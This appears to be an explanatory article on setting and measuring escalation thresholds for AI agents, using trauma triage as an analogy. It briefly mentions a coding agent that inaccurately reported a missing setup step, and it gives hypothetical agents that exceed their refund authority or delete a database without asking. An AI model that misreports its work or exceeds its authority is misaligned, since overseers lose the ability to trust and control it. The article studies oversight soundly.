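# When AI agents should hand decisions to humans: setting, measuring and governing escalation thresholds

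## What escalation is, and the two ways it goes wrong

Escalation happens when an AI agent, or a check placed around it, passes a decision to a human instead of acting. An agent that acts for people faces this choice in every case it handles, and it can escalate unnecessarily or fail to escalate when it should.

A loan applicant wants $12,000 to consolidate debts and has been in work for five years, with a debt-to-income ratio of 14.3% and a credit score of 712. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tests language models on cases like this. The model first predicted whether the lender had approved the loan, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt could include a statistic from past records, for example that lenders approved 91% of applications with a score above 700. An agent that approves on that basis will, about one time in eleven, grant a loan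 that a human would have refused. Escalating all eleven applications avoids that error but uses a loan officer's time on ten that did not need it. The models differed in how high the stated accuracy of a prediction had to be before they tended to act on it. Across the paper's main tasks, GPT-5-nano became as likely to act as to escalate at about 91%, and GPT-5-mini at about 53%.

An agent here is software that runs on a language model and takes actions as well as producing text. Computer Weekly gives the examples of updating customer databases and processing payments with no human directly involved. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that when an agent makes a tool call or commits a change, it has also chosen not to ask a human first.

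*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents in operation, treats escalation as an interruption. The agent stops work, passes the decision to a higher authority, and resumes only once that authority answers. The design allows the authority to be another agent with wider permissions, but more often it is a human reviewer, whose time is scarce.

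The trigger is whatever sets off the hand-over to a human. It may be a fixed rule. For example, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The trigger may also be a score that crosses a limit, the agent's own judgement that it is unsure, or a separate program that checks what the agent is about to do.

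### The ambulance crew's choice

Emergency medicine has worked on a similar choice for decades, and the first US guideline on it dates from 1976. In trauma triage, an ambulance crew decides whether to take an injured person to a specialist trauma centre or a local hospital. The highest-level trauma centres have a trauma surgeon in the building around the clock, while local hospitals are often closer and treat minor and moderate injuries well. Seriously injured adults do better in trauma centres. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found in-hospital mortality was 20% lower, and one-year mortality 25% lower, in top-level trauma centres than in other hospitals.

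According to *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026), crews have little time and little diagnostic information, and most patients turn out to have minor injuries. Crews also see the injury early, before its full effects have developed. They use a checklist of signs, such as a penetrating wound to the torso or a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure, along with their own judgement.

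Under-triage means a seriously injured patient goes to a hospital without a trauma centre. Over-triage means a patient with lesser injuries goes to the trauma centre and takes up staff and beds there. US trauma systems tolerate more over-triage than under-triage to avoid deaths, and aim for at most 35% for over-triage and 5% for under-triage.

An agent under-escalates when it acts alone on a case that should have gone to a human, and over-escalates when it passes on a case it could have handled. Anthropic, an AI company, describes the same tension in *trustworthy agents*: if an agent constantly stops, much of the benefit of having it is lost, but if it constantly presses on, it has to guess what the user wanted. Under-escalation is harder to notice because reviewers see every needless escalation, while a missed one stays among thousands of non-escalated decisions until somebody complains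 or goes looking for it.

### Four counts and four measures

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 300, or 3%, need a human. The figures are illustrative, but the 3% is close to a real one. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2024), in *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks*, found major trauma in 3.1% of injured patients brought in by ambulance. Suppose also that the agent escalates 1,210 decisions, including 240 of the 300 that need a human. Every decision then falls into one of four cells.

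| | Needed a human | Did not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 240 | 970 (over-escalation) | 1,210 |
| Not escalated | 60 (under-escalation) | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sorting cases into the two columns takes a reference standard, an agreed test, applied afterwards, of whether a case should have gone to a human. Given that, four measures follow:

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that need a human: 300 / 10,000 = 3%.
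- Sensitivity is the share of cases needing a human that the agent escalates: 240 / 300 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cases not needing a human that the agent keeps: 8,730 / 9,700 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of escalated cases that did need a human: 240 / 1,210 = 20%.

Sensitivity and specificity each stay within one column, so a change in the mix of cases does not by itself alter them. Positive predictive value runs across a row and depends heavily on prevalence:

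positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If only 1% of cases needed a human, the same agent would catch 80 of the 100 that did and needlessly escalate 990 of the other 9,900. Its positive predictive value would fall to 7.5%, so reviewers would see about thirteen cases for every one that needed them, even though the agent would be no worse at telling cases apart.

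Low prevalence also makes some measures of accuracy high even when many serious cases are missed. In the English study, when a crew decided against the trauma centre, the patient had a 98% chance of not having major trauma. Yet the crews' sensitivity was 46.7%, so they missed more than half of the patients with major trauma. If they had never chosen the trauma centre, the 98% would have fallen only to almost 97%. Likewise, if 300 of 10,000 cases need escalation, an agent that never escalates makes the right choice in 9,700 cases but misses all 300 that a human should have decided.

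Percentages for over-triage and over-escalation mean little without their denominator. In Ontario, Tillmann and colleagues counted 232,295 patients with minor injuries and no high-risk features, of whom 28,494 went first to a trauma centre, an over-triage rate of 12.3%. But those 28,494 made up 52.9% of all patients who arrived directly at a trauma centre. The gap is wider for the agent, whose 970 needless escalations are 10% of the cases that needed no human and 80% of the cases reviewers see.

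Computer scientists often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. It defines precision as the share of an agent's questions that were relevant, and recall as the share of the obstacles in its task that its questions addressed. No model scored consistently high on both.

### One threshold, two errors

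Many triggers score how likely a case is to need a human and escalate it if the score is above a cut-off, called the escalation threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the cases that need a human, but also escalates more of the cases that don't.

Blood pressure is a clear example because only the cut-off changes. In the studies that Newgard and colleagues reviewed, a systolic pressure below 90 identified only 4% to 5% of seriously injured older adults. A cut-off of 110 identified 13% to 29%, but it also flagged 7% to 17% of those without serious injuries. Whole checklists involve a similar trade-off. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 of them on the same 2,607 adults. The team's own "specific" checklist had a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 95%. Its "sensitive" checklist had a sensitivity of 72%, but specificity fell to 76%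 and positive predictive value fell from 17% to 7%.

The agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day faces the same trade-off. In the table below, only the threshold differs between the first three rows, and in the last row the agent has better information.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | Needless escalations | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 60% | 96% | 120 | 388 | 32% |
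| Starting threshold | 80% | 90% | 60 | 970 | 20% |
| Lower threshold | 90% | 80% | 30 | 1,940 | 12% |
| Better signal | 90% | 90% | 30 | 970 | 22% |

Halving the misses from 60 to 30 by changing only the threshold doubles the needless escalations, adding about 32 for each additional case caught. The better signal catches the same 30 additional cases without that increase.

The idea that the first three rows share one level of ability comes from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells cases apart from where that person draws the line. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to transfer patients to trauma centres. With H for sensitivity and F for the share of minor cases transferred (one minus specificity),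 their measure of discrimination is

d′ = ln(H / (1 − H)) − ln(F / (1 − F))

For the agent, d′ is about 3.6 in each of the first three rows and 4.4 in the last.

The doctors' threshold for transferring patients differed greatly between an online simulation and their actual practice. In the simulation they transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. In practice, the median doctor saw 9 severely injured patients a year and the median number transferred was 2; for minor injuries the medians were 579 and 15. Their ability to distinguish severe from minor injuries was broadly similar in both settings, with a median d′ of 1.9 in the simulation and 2.44 in practice, but they were much less willing to transfer patients in practice. The comparison is rough, because half of the simulated injuries were severe and the simulation left out much of the difficulty of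 arranging a real transfer. Individual doctors' thresholds in the two settings also did not correlate, so a test of this kind may be a poor guide to the threshold someone uses at work.

Both problems can occur together. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* (2012) studied 168 emergency doctors responding to written cases and found that many were poor at telling cases apart and most also set a high bar for transfer. The way to fix an agent that escalates too little depends on which problem it has. Lowering the threshold will help if the agent ranks cases well but its threshold is too high, whereas if it cannot tell the cases apart, a lower threshold will only replace missed escalations with unnecessary ones.

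English ambulance crews provide evidence that a better signal can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Fuller and colleagues applied the mandatory steps of the West Midlands checklist to the recorded data of 2,757 patients. This identified 443 of the 959 with major trauma and wrongly flagged 224 of the 1,798 others. In their actual decisions, the crews, who could see the patients and combined checklists with clinical judgement, identified 446 and wrongly flagged 95. Sensitivity was almost identical, but the crews made fewer than half as many needless referrals.

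### How far the analogy carries

Escalation is hard for the same reasons triage is. Serious cases are rare, so even a fairly specific trigger produces mostly needless referrals. Specialists are also scarce, and a trauma team treating one patient is unavailable to the next. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a similar constraint, in which several agents share one human's attention. The right choice for one agent then depends on whether the human is available and what the other agents need.

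Four English ambulance services together carried 47,513 patients with non-trivial injuries in four months. The agent in the example makes more decisions than that in its first five days. At that volume, an error rate that would be tolerable in one doctor's practice produces hundreds of errors a week. The volume also lets a company gather in days as many cases as a triage study needs months or years to collect, provided that the company has a reference standard to judge them by.

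It is also less clear what counts as one case for an agent than for a crew, which chooses one destination per patient. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing from code it had inspected, when the code contained that step. A supervisor could have stepped in after the failed read, checked later claims more closely, or let the agent carry on. Neither mistake looks like an emergency, and whether to intervene depends on the sequence.

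An agent's errors also cluster more than people's do. Human errors cluster to some extent, and the English crews' sensitivity fell from 80.6% for children under 16 to 22.7% for patients over 90. But an agent that makes all 10,000 decisions with one model can repeat the same mistake wherever the same circumstances occur. If each of the 300 cases had an independent 20% chance of being missed, the daily number of misses would stay between about 46 and 74 on 19 days out of 20. With a new type of fraud that the model does not recognise, the misses are no longer independent, because the model misses every case of it.

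Using other models as a check is less helpful than it might seem, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These results come from exam questions rather than escalation decisions, so the figures may not transfer exactly, but they are a reason to doubt that a second model will catch what the first one missed.

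The analogy is weakest after the handoff. Trauma centres have a measured benefit, at least for younger adults; for older patients, some studies find lower mortality and others find no effect. Nothing comparable guarantees that a reviewer will decide better than the agent. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past, and a tired reviewer may approve whatever arrives. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid this problem by treating the human's preference as the correct answer, so in their model escalation uses labour but never produces a mistake. A lender, however, cares whether the borrower repays. If an agent's decisions on a group of loans are right 91% of the time by that test, escalating them improves the results only if the loan officer is wrong less than 9% of the time.

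## Deciding which cases should have gone to a human

Someone must decide which cases needed a human before anyone can calculate an agent's error rate, such as 60 missed out of 300. A different decision would give a different rate for the same behaviour.

A study of English ambulance crews shows how large the difference can be. The 46.7% sensitivity that Fuller and colleagues found came from scoring the crews' decisions against a definition of major trauma agreed by a panel of clinicians. When the researchers scored the same decisions against a narrower test, whether the patient needed an urgent intervention such as emergency surgery, sensitivity rose to 80.0%, while specificity barely changed, from 94.5% to 94.0%. Knowing only one of the two sensitivity figures could affect whether a manager tells crews to take far more patients to trauma centres or leaves their practice unchanged.

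### Severity, treatment or benefit

The traditional standard in trauma care is the Injury Severity Score, which grades physical damage. A coder rates each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable), squares the worst rating from each of the three worst-affected body regions, and adds the squares. Doctors usually call a score of 16 or more major trauma, so injuries rated 3, 2 and 2 qualify (9 + 4 + 4 = 17), but injuries rated 3, 2 and 1 do not (9 + 4 + 1 = 14). Lossius, Rehn and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating trauma triage precision*, trace this threshold to a large American study in which patients with scores above 15 had at least a 10% risk of dying.

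Trauma registries already hold the score, so it is easy to use. But *Injured patients who would benefit from expedited major trauma centre care* (Fuller, Keating and colleagues, 2021) lists several faults. A second injury in the same region adds nothing to the score, and a hospital that scans patients more thoroughly will find more injuries to count. Two patients with the same score can also need very different treatment. Some patients above the threshold do well in a local hospital, and some below it need immediate help. *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, a Swedish study, counted 102 patients as having injuries too minor to justify the full trauma team they received, yet 21 of them needed an emergency intervention.

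Counting urgent interventions instead would catch those 21, but hospital records show what doctors did, which may differ from what the patient needed. Surgeons in a general hospital sometimes remove a damaged spleen that a trauma centre would have left to heal, and the operation makes the patient appear to have needed a trauma centre. The records can also mislead when a patient needed an operation but the hospital lacked the expertise to perform it.

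The English definition instead starts from who would benefit from going straight to a trauma centre. Seventeen clinicians met in Sheffield in September 2019 to decide who that was. Fuller and colleagues point out that a decapitated patient has major trauma but cannot benefit from a trauma centre. The panel's definition covers patients who need urgent interventions, have particular serious injuries, or have lesser injuries that add up to a score of 16 or more. It excludes those who would not benefit from the treatment or would not want it, such as people with unsurvivable injuries, very frail people and people who have refused such care in advance.

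This takes more work than applying a cut-off, because the panel had to go through the standard dictionary of injuries one entry at a time. It also involves value judgements, so the researchers consulted two groups of public representatives, 27 people in total, about the definition. The representatives agreed that a trauma centre was the wrong place for people with advanced frailty, but disagreed about whether age alone should count.

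In *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool* (Fuller, Howes and colleagues, 2024), the experts who wrote the crews' checklist agreed on the definition as part of the design, and added open fractures and skull fractures to the checklist because the definition included them.

Small changes to a standard may matter little. Lossius and colleagues applied eight definitions of major trauma to 1,384 patients at one Norwegian hospital. When they defined major trauma by injury score alone, the hospital had failed to call its trauma team for 23.4% of major trauma patients, and 66.9% of the patients who got the team did not have major trauma. Adding deaths, penetrating wounds and long stays in intensive care to the definition hardly changed either figure. But when they counted only deaths and penetrating wounds, the number of major trauma patients fell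 from 470 to 132, the first rate fell to 12.9%, and the second rose to 89.4%.

### The Cribari matrix and its rivals

Hospitals have their own version of the ambulance crew's choice. When a crew calls ahead, staff must decide whether to summon the full trauma team, a smaller team or nobody. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) gives a simple way to check those decisions afterwards, known as the Cribari matrix. It sorts patients by the response they got and by whether they had a major injury, usually a score above 15. Two rates follow:

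over-triage = full-team patients without a major injury / all full-team patients

under-triage = patients with a major injury but no full team / all patients without a full team

The college tells hospitals to review the apparent errors each month and calculate the rates only after that review. Hospitals therefore use the matrix to find cases worth reading, and a person makes the final judgement.

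The Need for Trauma Intervention test ignores the injury score and looks at what happened to the patient. As *Evaluating age-based vital sign cutoffs for pediatric trauma* sets it out, a patient meets the test with any one of six events:

- death within 60 hours
- a transfusion of red blood cells within four hours
- surgery within 90 minutes
- an image-guided procedure within 90 minutes
- mechanical ventilation within three days
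- three days or more in intensive care.

The Standardized Triage Assessment Tool combines the two methods, counting an error only when the matrix and the intervention test agree (Harrigan, Boremski and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of nonphysician, technology-guided alert level selection*). Suppose a patient scores 20, never sees the full team, needs none of the six interventions and goes home after two days. The matrix would count this as under-triage, but the combined tool would not.

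The choice of tool can decide whether a hospital meets its targets. Roden-Foreman, Rapier and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Cribari gridlock 2*, applied the matrix and the combined tool to 97,282 patient visits at 38 American trauma centres. By the matrix, under-triage was 17.19% and over-triage was 53.49%, both above the American limits of 5% and 35%. By the combined tool, they were 3.55% and 30.79%, both within the limits. Thede, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Cribari, does it apply in real time?*, found that adding the intervention test lowered measured over-triage from 73% to 56% across 552 full-team calls at a single centre.

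The combined tool counts an error only when two tests agree, so it can never find more errors than either test alone, and its lower rates don't show that it is more accurate. Better evidence is that the errors it found were more closely related than the matrix's to most of the outcomes that Roden-Foreman and colleagues examined, including complications and length of stay. Some of that relationship is built in, though, because a long stay in intensive care is one of the six events.

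Reading patients' records is slower, but reviewers need not read every one. Dunham, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients*, studied 1,031 patients at an Ohio trauma centre who had not been given a trauma team. By the injury score, 218 of them had major trauma. The researchers instead sorted patients by bleeding inside the skull, level of consciousness and injury score, and read the records only for the roughly 12% of cases that these measures left in doubt. They concluded that 113 patients had been under-triaged.

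### Four standards for an agent

A company could say a case should have gone to a human if the agent got it wrong, if serious harm followed, if the agent had no authority to decide it, or if a human would have decided it better. These invented cases show how much the answer can depend on which criterion the company uses.

- **Refund.** A company owes a customer $900. The agent pays it, although the company requires approval for any refund over $500.
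- **Invoice.** The agent pays a $40,000 invoice, which is within its limit. A fraudster had changed the supplier's bank details in the company's records, and the money is gone. The payments staff use the same records and would have paid too.
- **Late fee.** A man asks a bank to waive a $60 late fee on his dead father's account and attaches the death certificate. The bank waives such fees, but the agent misreads the scan and refuses. A clerk would have read it correctly.

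| Should it have gone to a human? | Refund | Invoice | Late fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| The harm was serious | No | Yes | No |
| The agent lacked authority | Yes | No | No |
| A human would have decided better | No | No | Yes |

Whether the agent was wrong is often the easiest of these to check, because a supplier later complains or a borrower stops paying. It is harder to check for escalated cases, where the human's decision replaces the agent's, so the company must also record what the agent would have done. More importantly, an error alone is a poor reason to escalate. Sending the invoice to the payments staff would have used their time and still lost the $40,000. This standard also gives a wrongful $60 fee the same weight as a $40,000 loss.

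Serious harm is closer to what a company cares about, but like the injury score it measures severity, and it has the same weakness. The lost $40,000 is like an unsurvivable injury because the damage was severe but the specialist could not have prevented it. Harm also depends on luck. If an agent deletes a customer database without asking, its decision is equally bad whether or not somebody later finds a backup, but this standard counts the case only if no backup is found. A company could instead judge the harm that a decision risked, which would take luck out of the result but require somebody to estimate the risk.

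Triage has a direct counterpart to the test of whether an agent lacked authority. One method in the Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) takes the patients who met a hospital's own written criteria for a trauma team and counts those who did not get one. If 100 patients met the criteria and five got no team, under-triage is 5%. A reviewer can settle such cases for an agent from its log, without waiting for an outcome or guessing what a human would have done. This standard also counts the refund as a case that should have gone to a human. The company has good reason to want to know about it, because the agent broke a limit and next time the customer may not be owed the money.

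But compliance with a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good. Fuller and colleagues estimated that the mandatory steps of the West Midlands checklist would have missed more than half of the patients with major trauma. A crew that followed those steps exactly would have made no errors by the Washington method. An agent can likewise misread every death certificate without exceeding its permissions.

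Asking whether a human would have decided better comes closest to the purpose of escalation. The English panel used a similar test when it asked who would benefit from a trauma centre. This test is also the hardest to apply, because there is no human decision to compare with the agent's. The company has to give the case to a reviewer afterwards and hide both the agent's answer and the outcome. Similarly, the paramedics who coded the ambulance records in the English study did not know which patients had met the definition of major trauma. The reviewer should also have only the time and information that would have been available on the day. A panel of experts with a whole afternoon would beat the agent more often than a clerk with two minutes would, so the agent would seem to have missed more cases that it should have escalated.

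This standard is only as good as the reviewers. If they approve whatever the agent proposes, they never decide better than it does, so no case counts as needing a human and the agent's under-escalation isn't measured. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the human is always right, which has the opposite effect because every disagreement then counts as the agent's mistake.

A sensible approach is to use how much a human would likely have improved the decision as the main standard, and to count breaches of authority separately because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. A simple permission check would have stopped the refund, while preventing the late fee requires a better way to detect that the agent has misread a document. The company can then use errors and serious harm to select cases for somebody to read, as the injury score is used in the Cribari matrix. This will miss some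 cases, so the company also needs to read a sample of the decisions that seemed to go well. It must also decide how much better the human's decision has to be, since correcting a $60 fee may not be worth a clerk's time.

### The same errors as different percentages

The choice of denominator affects under-triage rates as well as over-triage rates, even when everyone agrees which cases were errors. Tillmann and colleagues studied 281,268 injured people aged 16 or over who came to Ontario's emergency departments between April 2009 and March 2020. They classed an injury as severe if it scored 16 or more or if the patient died within 24 hours. Of 37,174 severely injured patients, 23,597 went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. The table shows two under-triage rates alongside the two over-triage rates given earlier. The 10.4% comes from applying the matrix formula to the study's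 counts.

| Error | Patients | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 23,597 | 37,174 severe injuries | 63.5% |
| Under-triage | 23,597 | 227,398 arrivals at other hospitals | 10.4% |
| Over-triage | 28,494 | 232,295 minor injuries | 12.3% |
| Over-triage | 28,494 | 53,870 arrivals at trauma centres | 52.9% |

Somebody could use figures for the same patients to argue that Ontario sends far too few patients to trauma centres, by quoting 63.5% and 12.3%, or too many, by quoting 10.4% and 52.9%.

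The rates also depend on whom a study includes. Tillmann and colleagues left out people treated at a local hospital and sent straight home. Including them would have added many minor injuries and lowered the 12.3% rate, but the 52.9% rate would have stayed the same because none of them went to a trauma centre. The study includes some people who made their own way to hospital, so ambulance crews did not make all the errors.

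The researchers compared trends in under-triage before and after Ontario introduced new triage rules in 2015, adjusting for changes in the patients. Under-triage fell by 15.2% in relative terms when the rules took full effect, enough to take a rate of 63.5% down to about 54%. It then rose by 2.4% a year, a pace that would cancel the improvement in about seven years. The researchers had no ambulance records to check why, but they suggest that crews went back to relying on their own impressions as time passed after their training.

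The trend in over-triage depended on the denominator. Over-triage fell by 3.8% a year after the change as a share of minor injuries, but stayed level as a share of trauma-centre arrivals because total arrivals were also falling, by 4.2% a year.

A change of rules can even raise the error rate while the number of errors falls. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) compared old and new criteria for calling the trauma team at five Swedish hospitals. Under the new criteria, the number of severely injured patients who did not get the full team fell from 50 to 39. But calls for a smaller team also fell, from 988 to 531, which shrank the denominator in the matrix formula. Under-triage by that formula rose from 4.8% to 7.1%, past the 5% limit. Measured as a share of severely injured patients, it fell from 53.8% to 49.4%.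 Neither change in the rate was statistically significant, but a hospital could appear to get worse in this way mainly because it had stopped making unnecessary calls.

The matrix's under-triage rate is close to useless for an agent. An agent that never escalates misses all 300 cases that needed a human, but these are only 3% of its 10,000 non-escalated decisions, so it meets the 5% limit. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* reports a similar criticism from trauma care, that the matrix understates under-triage where most injuries are minor. The useful rate is the share of cases needing a human that the agent failed to escalate, which is one minus its sensitivity.

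A 5% limit on that rate is much more demanding. Dunham and colleagues found seven studies that counted under-triage as a share of severely injured patients, with rates from 15.3% to 84.6%. An agent with 95% sensitivity would do better than the triage in any of these studies, although the comparison is loose because the cases are so different.

Suppose the agent reaches 95% and escalates 285 of the 300 cases that need a human. The company also sets a 35% limit on over-escalation. Experts in trauma care do not all interpret that limit the same way. Fuller and colleagues' comparison of 22 checklists gives the American target as a specificity of 65% to 75%, which means over-triage is calculated as a share of the patients with minor injuries. In the American College of Surgeons matrix, it is calculated as a share of the patients who got the full team.

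If the limit applies to the 9,700 cases that did not need a human, the agent may escalate up to 35% of them, or 3,395. With the 285 that did need one, reviewers could receive 3,680 cases a day. If the limit applies to the cases escalated, at most 35% of those may be needless, so the agent may escalate about 438 cases a day, including 153 needless ones.

| What the 35% is a share of | Escalations a day | Needless | Positive predictive value | Specificity required |
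|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases not needing a human | 3,680 | 3,395 | 8% | 65% |
| Cases escalated | 438 | 153 | 65% | 98.4% |

The agent in the running example could meet the looser limit just by lowering its threshold. It can already combine 90% sensitivity with 80% specificity, and reducing specificity to 65% would raise sensitivity to about 95%. To meet the stricter limit at any threshold, it would need a far better signal, because even at 96% specificity it catches only 60% of the cases that need a human.

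Hospitals have a practical reason to calculate over-triage as a share of the patients who got the trauma team. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* explains that a Norwegian hospital treated about 3,400 people a year with minor injuries, a group that was hard to define and that staff rarely considered for the team. An agent's log contains all its decisions, so a company can calculate two rates once it has decided what counts as a case. The first is the share of cases not needing a human that the agent escalated anyway, which together with sensitivity measures how well the agent tells cases apart. The second is the share of escalations that were unnecessary. It describes what reviewers face each day, so a limit on their workload should use this rate.

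## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

The right escalation threshold depends on the cost of a missed case and the cost of a review. A company that can estimate both costs can find the threshold with a short calculation.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a review costs $5 of a clerk's time and a mistake costs $100. If the agent has a 4% chance of being wrong, acting loses $4 on average (0.04 × $100). That is less than the cost of the review, so the agent should act. At 6% the average loss is $6, so the agent should escalate. The break-even point is 5%, which is the review cost divided by the error cost.

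More generally, let q be the chance that the agent is wrong, R the cost of a review and E the cost of an error. Acting costs q × E on average and escalating costs R, so the agent should escalate when

q × E > R, or equivalently q > R / E

With a $5 review, the threshold is 10% if an error costs $50, 5% if it costs $100 and 2% if it costs $250.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost, provided the agent estimates its own accuracy correctly. If it underestimates its chance of error by three percentage points, a 5% threshold works like an 8% one.

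The same formula gives the cost ratio implied by a model's behaviour. GPT-5-nano's switching point of 91% accuracy would be right if an error cost about 11 times as much as a review, and GPT-5-mini's 53% would be right if it cost about twice as much. If a review costs $5, the implied cost of an error is about $55 for GPT-5-nano and $11 for GPT-5-mini. A company that deploys either model without checking its threshold accepts that model's implied error cost by default.

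The proof assumes that the human is always right. If reviewers get a share h of the escalated cases wrong, escalating costs R + h × E, and the agent should escalate only when

q > R / E + h

If reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, the threshold for a $100 error rises from 5% to 8%. R should also include any loss from waiting for the answer.

One agent may need several thresholds, because its errors differ in cost. If a review costs $5, the threshold is an 8.3% chance of error for a $60 late fee and 0.0125%, or one in 8,000, for a $40,000 payment. Checking whether an agent can recognise a risk that small would take tens of thousands of past cases. Where an error would be very costly, a company may do better with a fixed rule, such as human approval for every payment above a certain amount.

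Doctors use similar reasoning when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed this treatment-threshold approach in papers published in 1975 and 1980. If treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a harm H to one who does not, and p is the chance of disease, treatment is worthwhile when

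p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B)

This is the same rule in another form. A needless review wastes $5, so H is $5. A review that prevents a $100 error still costs $5, so B is $95, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 95) = 5%. The medical form also gives the number of needless reviews worth accepting to catch one error: 19 at a 5% threshold, 49 at 2% and 9 at 10%.

### Comparing triggers by net benefit

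An agent that attaches a probability to each case can apply the rule directly. But many triggers only sort cases into two groups, as an ambulance checklist does. To choose between them, a company can calculate the net benefit of each, which is the share of cases correctly escalated minus a penalty for the needless ones:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t)

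Here t is the threshold, and t / (1 − t) is the weight of one needless escalation. At a 5% threshold, this weight is 1/19.

Fuller and colleagues used this measure to compare 22 checklists for ambulance crews. They first discarded 18 of them, because one of the other four, or a mixture of two of them, did better however the two errors were weighted. The checklist used in the Australian state of Victoria, for example, had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 75%, while the team's own "sensitive" checklist had 72% and 76%.

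The table compares three of the remaining four, using the study's prevalence of 3.1%. Of 10,000 injured patients, 310 would have major trauma and 9,690 would not. The last three columns give the net benefit per 10,000 patients at each threshold.

| Checklist (sensitivity / specificity) | Correctly sent | Needlessly sent | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (0.72 / 0.76) | 223 | 2,326 | **176** | 101 | −35 |
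| Balanced (0.58 / 0.87) | 180 | 1,260 | 154 | **114** | 40 |
| Specific (0.37 / 0.95) | 115 | 485 | 105 | 89 | **61** |
| Send everyone | 310 | 9,690 | 112 | −200 | −767 |

At the 5% threshold, the sensitive checklist scores 223 − 2,326 / 19 = 101 and the balanced one scores 180 − 1,260 / 19 = 114. The balanced checklist is as useful as one that found 114 patients with major trauma and sent nobody needlessly. At 2% the divisor is 49, so needless referrals lower the score much less and the sensitive checklist scores highest. At 10% the divisor is 9, and the sensitive checklist does worse than sending nobody to a trauma centre.

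At a 2% threshold, sending every patient is better than using the specific checklist. Fuller and colleagues calculate that a patient this checklist does not flag still has about a 2% chance of major trauma, so even unflagged patients are just about worth sending.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each trigger and others for escalating everything and escalating nothing. The best choice is the one whose line is highest at the company's own threshold. On Fuller and colleagues' curves, the specific checklist is best if 6 to 16 needless referrals are acceptable for each patient correctly sent, which corresponds to thresholds of about 6% to 14%. The rounded figures in the table give a range of about 5 to 12 needless referrals instead. A prevalence of 2.4%, which is within the study's margin of error, would reproduce the published range. A small change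 in the prevalence of serious cases can therefore change which trigger is best.

The study scored the checklists from the crews' records, without their own judgement, so the results apply to the checklists rather than to actual triage.

The same calculation can be done in dollars for the agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day, 300 of which need a human. Each correct escalation saves the cost of an error minus $5 for the review, and each unnecessary one wastes $5. The table shows the daily saving compared with never escalating, assuming that reviewers correct every error they receive.

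| Setting | Caught | Needless | $50 error | $100 error | $250 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 180 | 388 | $6,160 | $15,160 | $42,160 |
| Starting threshold | 240 | 970 | $5,950 | $17,950 | $53,950 |
| Lower threshold | 270 | 1,940 | $2,450 | $15,950 | $56,450 |
| Escalate everything | 300 | 9,700 | −$35,000 | −$20,000 | $25,000 |
| Better signal | 270 | 970 | $7,300 | $20,800 | $61,300 |

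Without the better signal, the higher threshold is best when an error costs $50, the starting threshold when it costs $100 and the lower threshold when it costs $250. The better signal would save a further $1,140 to $4,850 a day, depending on the cost of an error, and the company should pay no more than that saving for it.

The best threshold also depends on how often decisions need a human. If only 1% did, the starting threshold would replace the lower one as the best choice for $250 errors, saving $14,650 a day instead of $12,150. A company that minimises cost will therefore miss a larger share of serious cases as they become rarer.

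### Where the 5% and 35% limits came from

The American limits on triage errors were set without weighing the harm from one error against the cost of the other. The American College of Surgeons manual of 2014 says that under-triage "could be as high as 5 percent" when hospitals count severely injured patients taken to the wrong place. If they count only preventable deaths, the target is 1% or less. For over-triage, the manual gives a range of 25% to 35% on the grounds that "most agree" it is acceptable.

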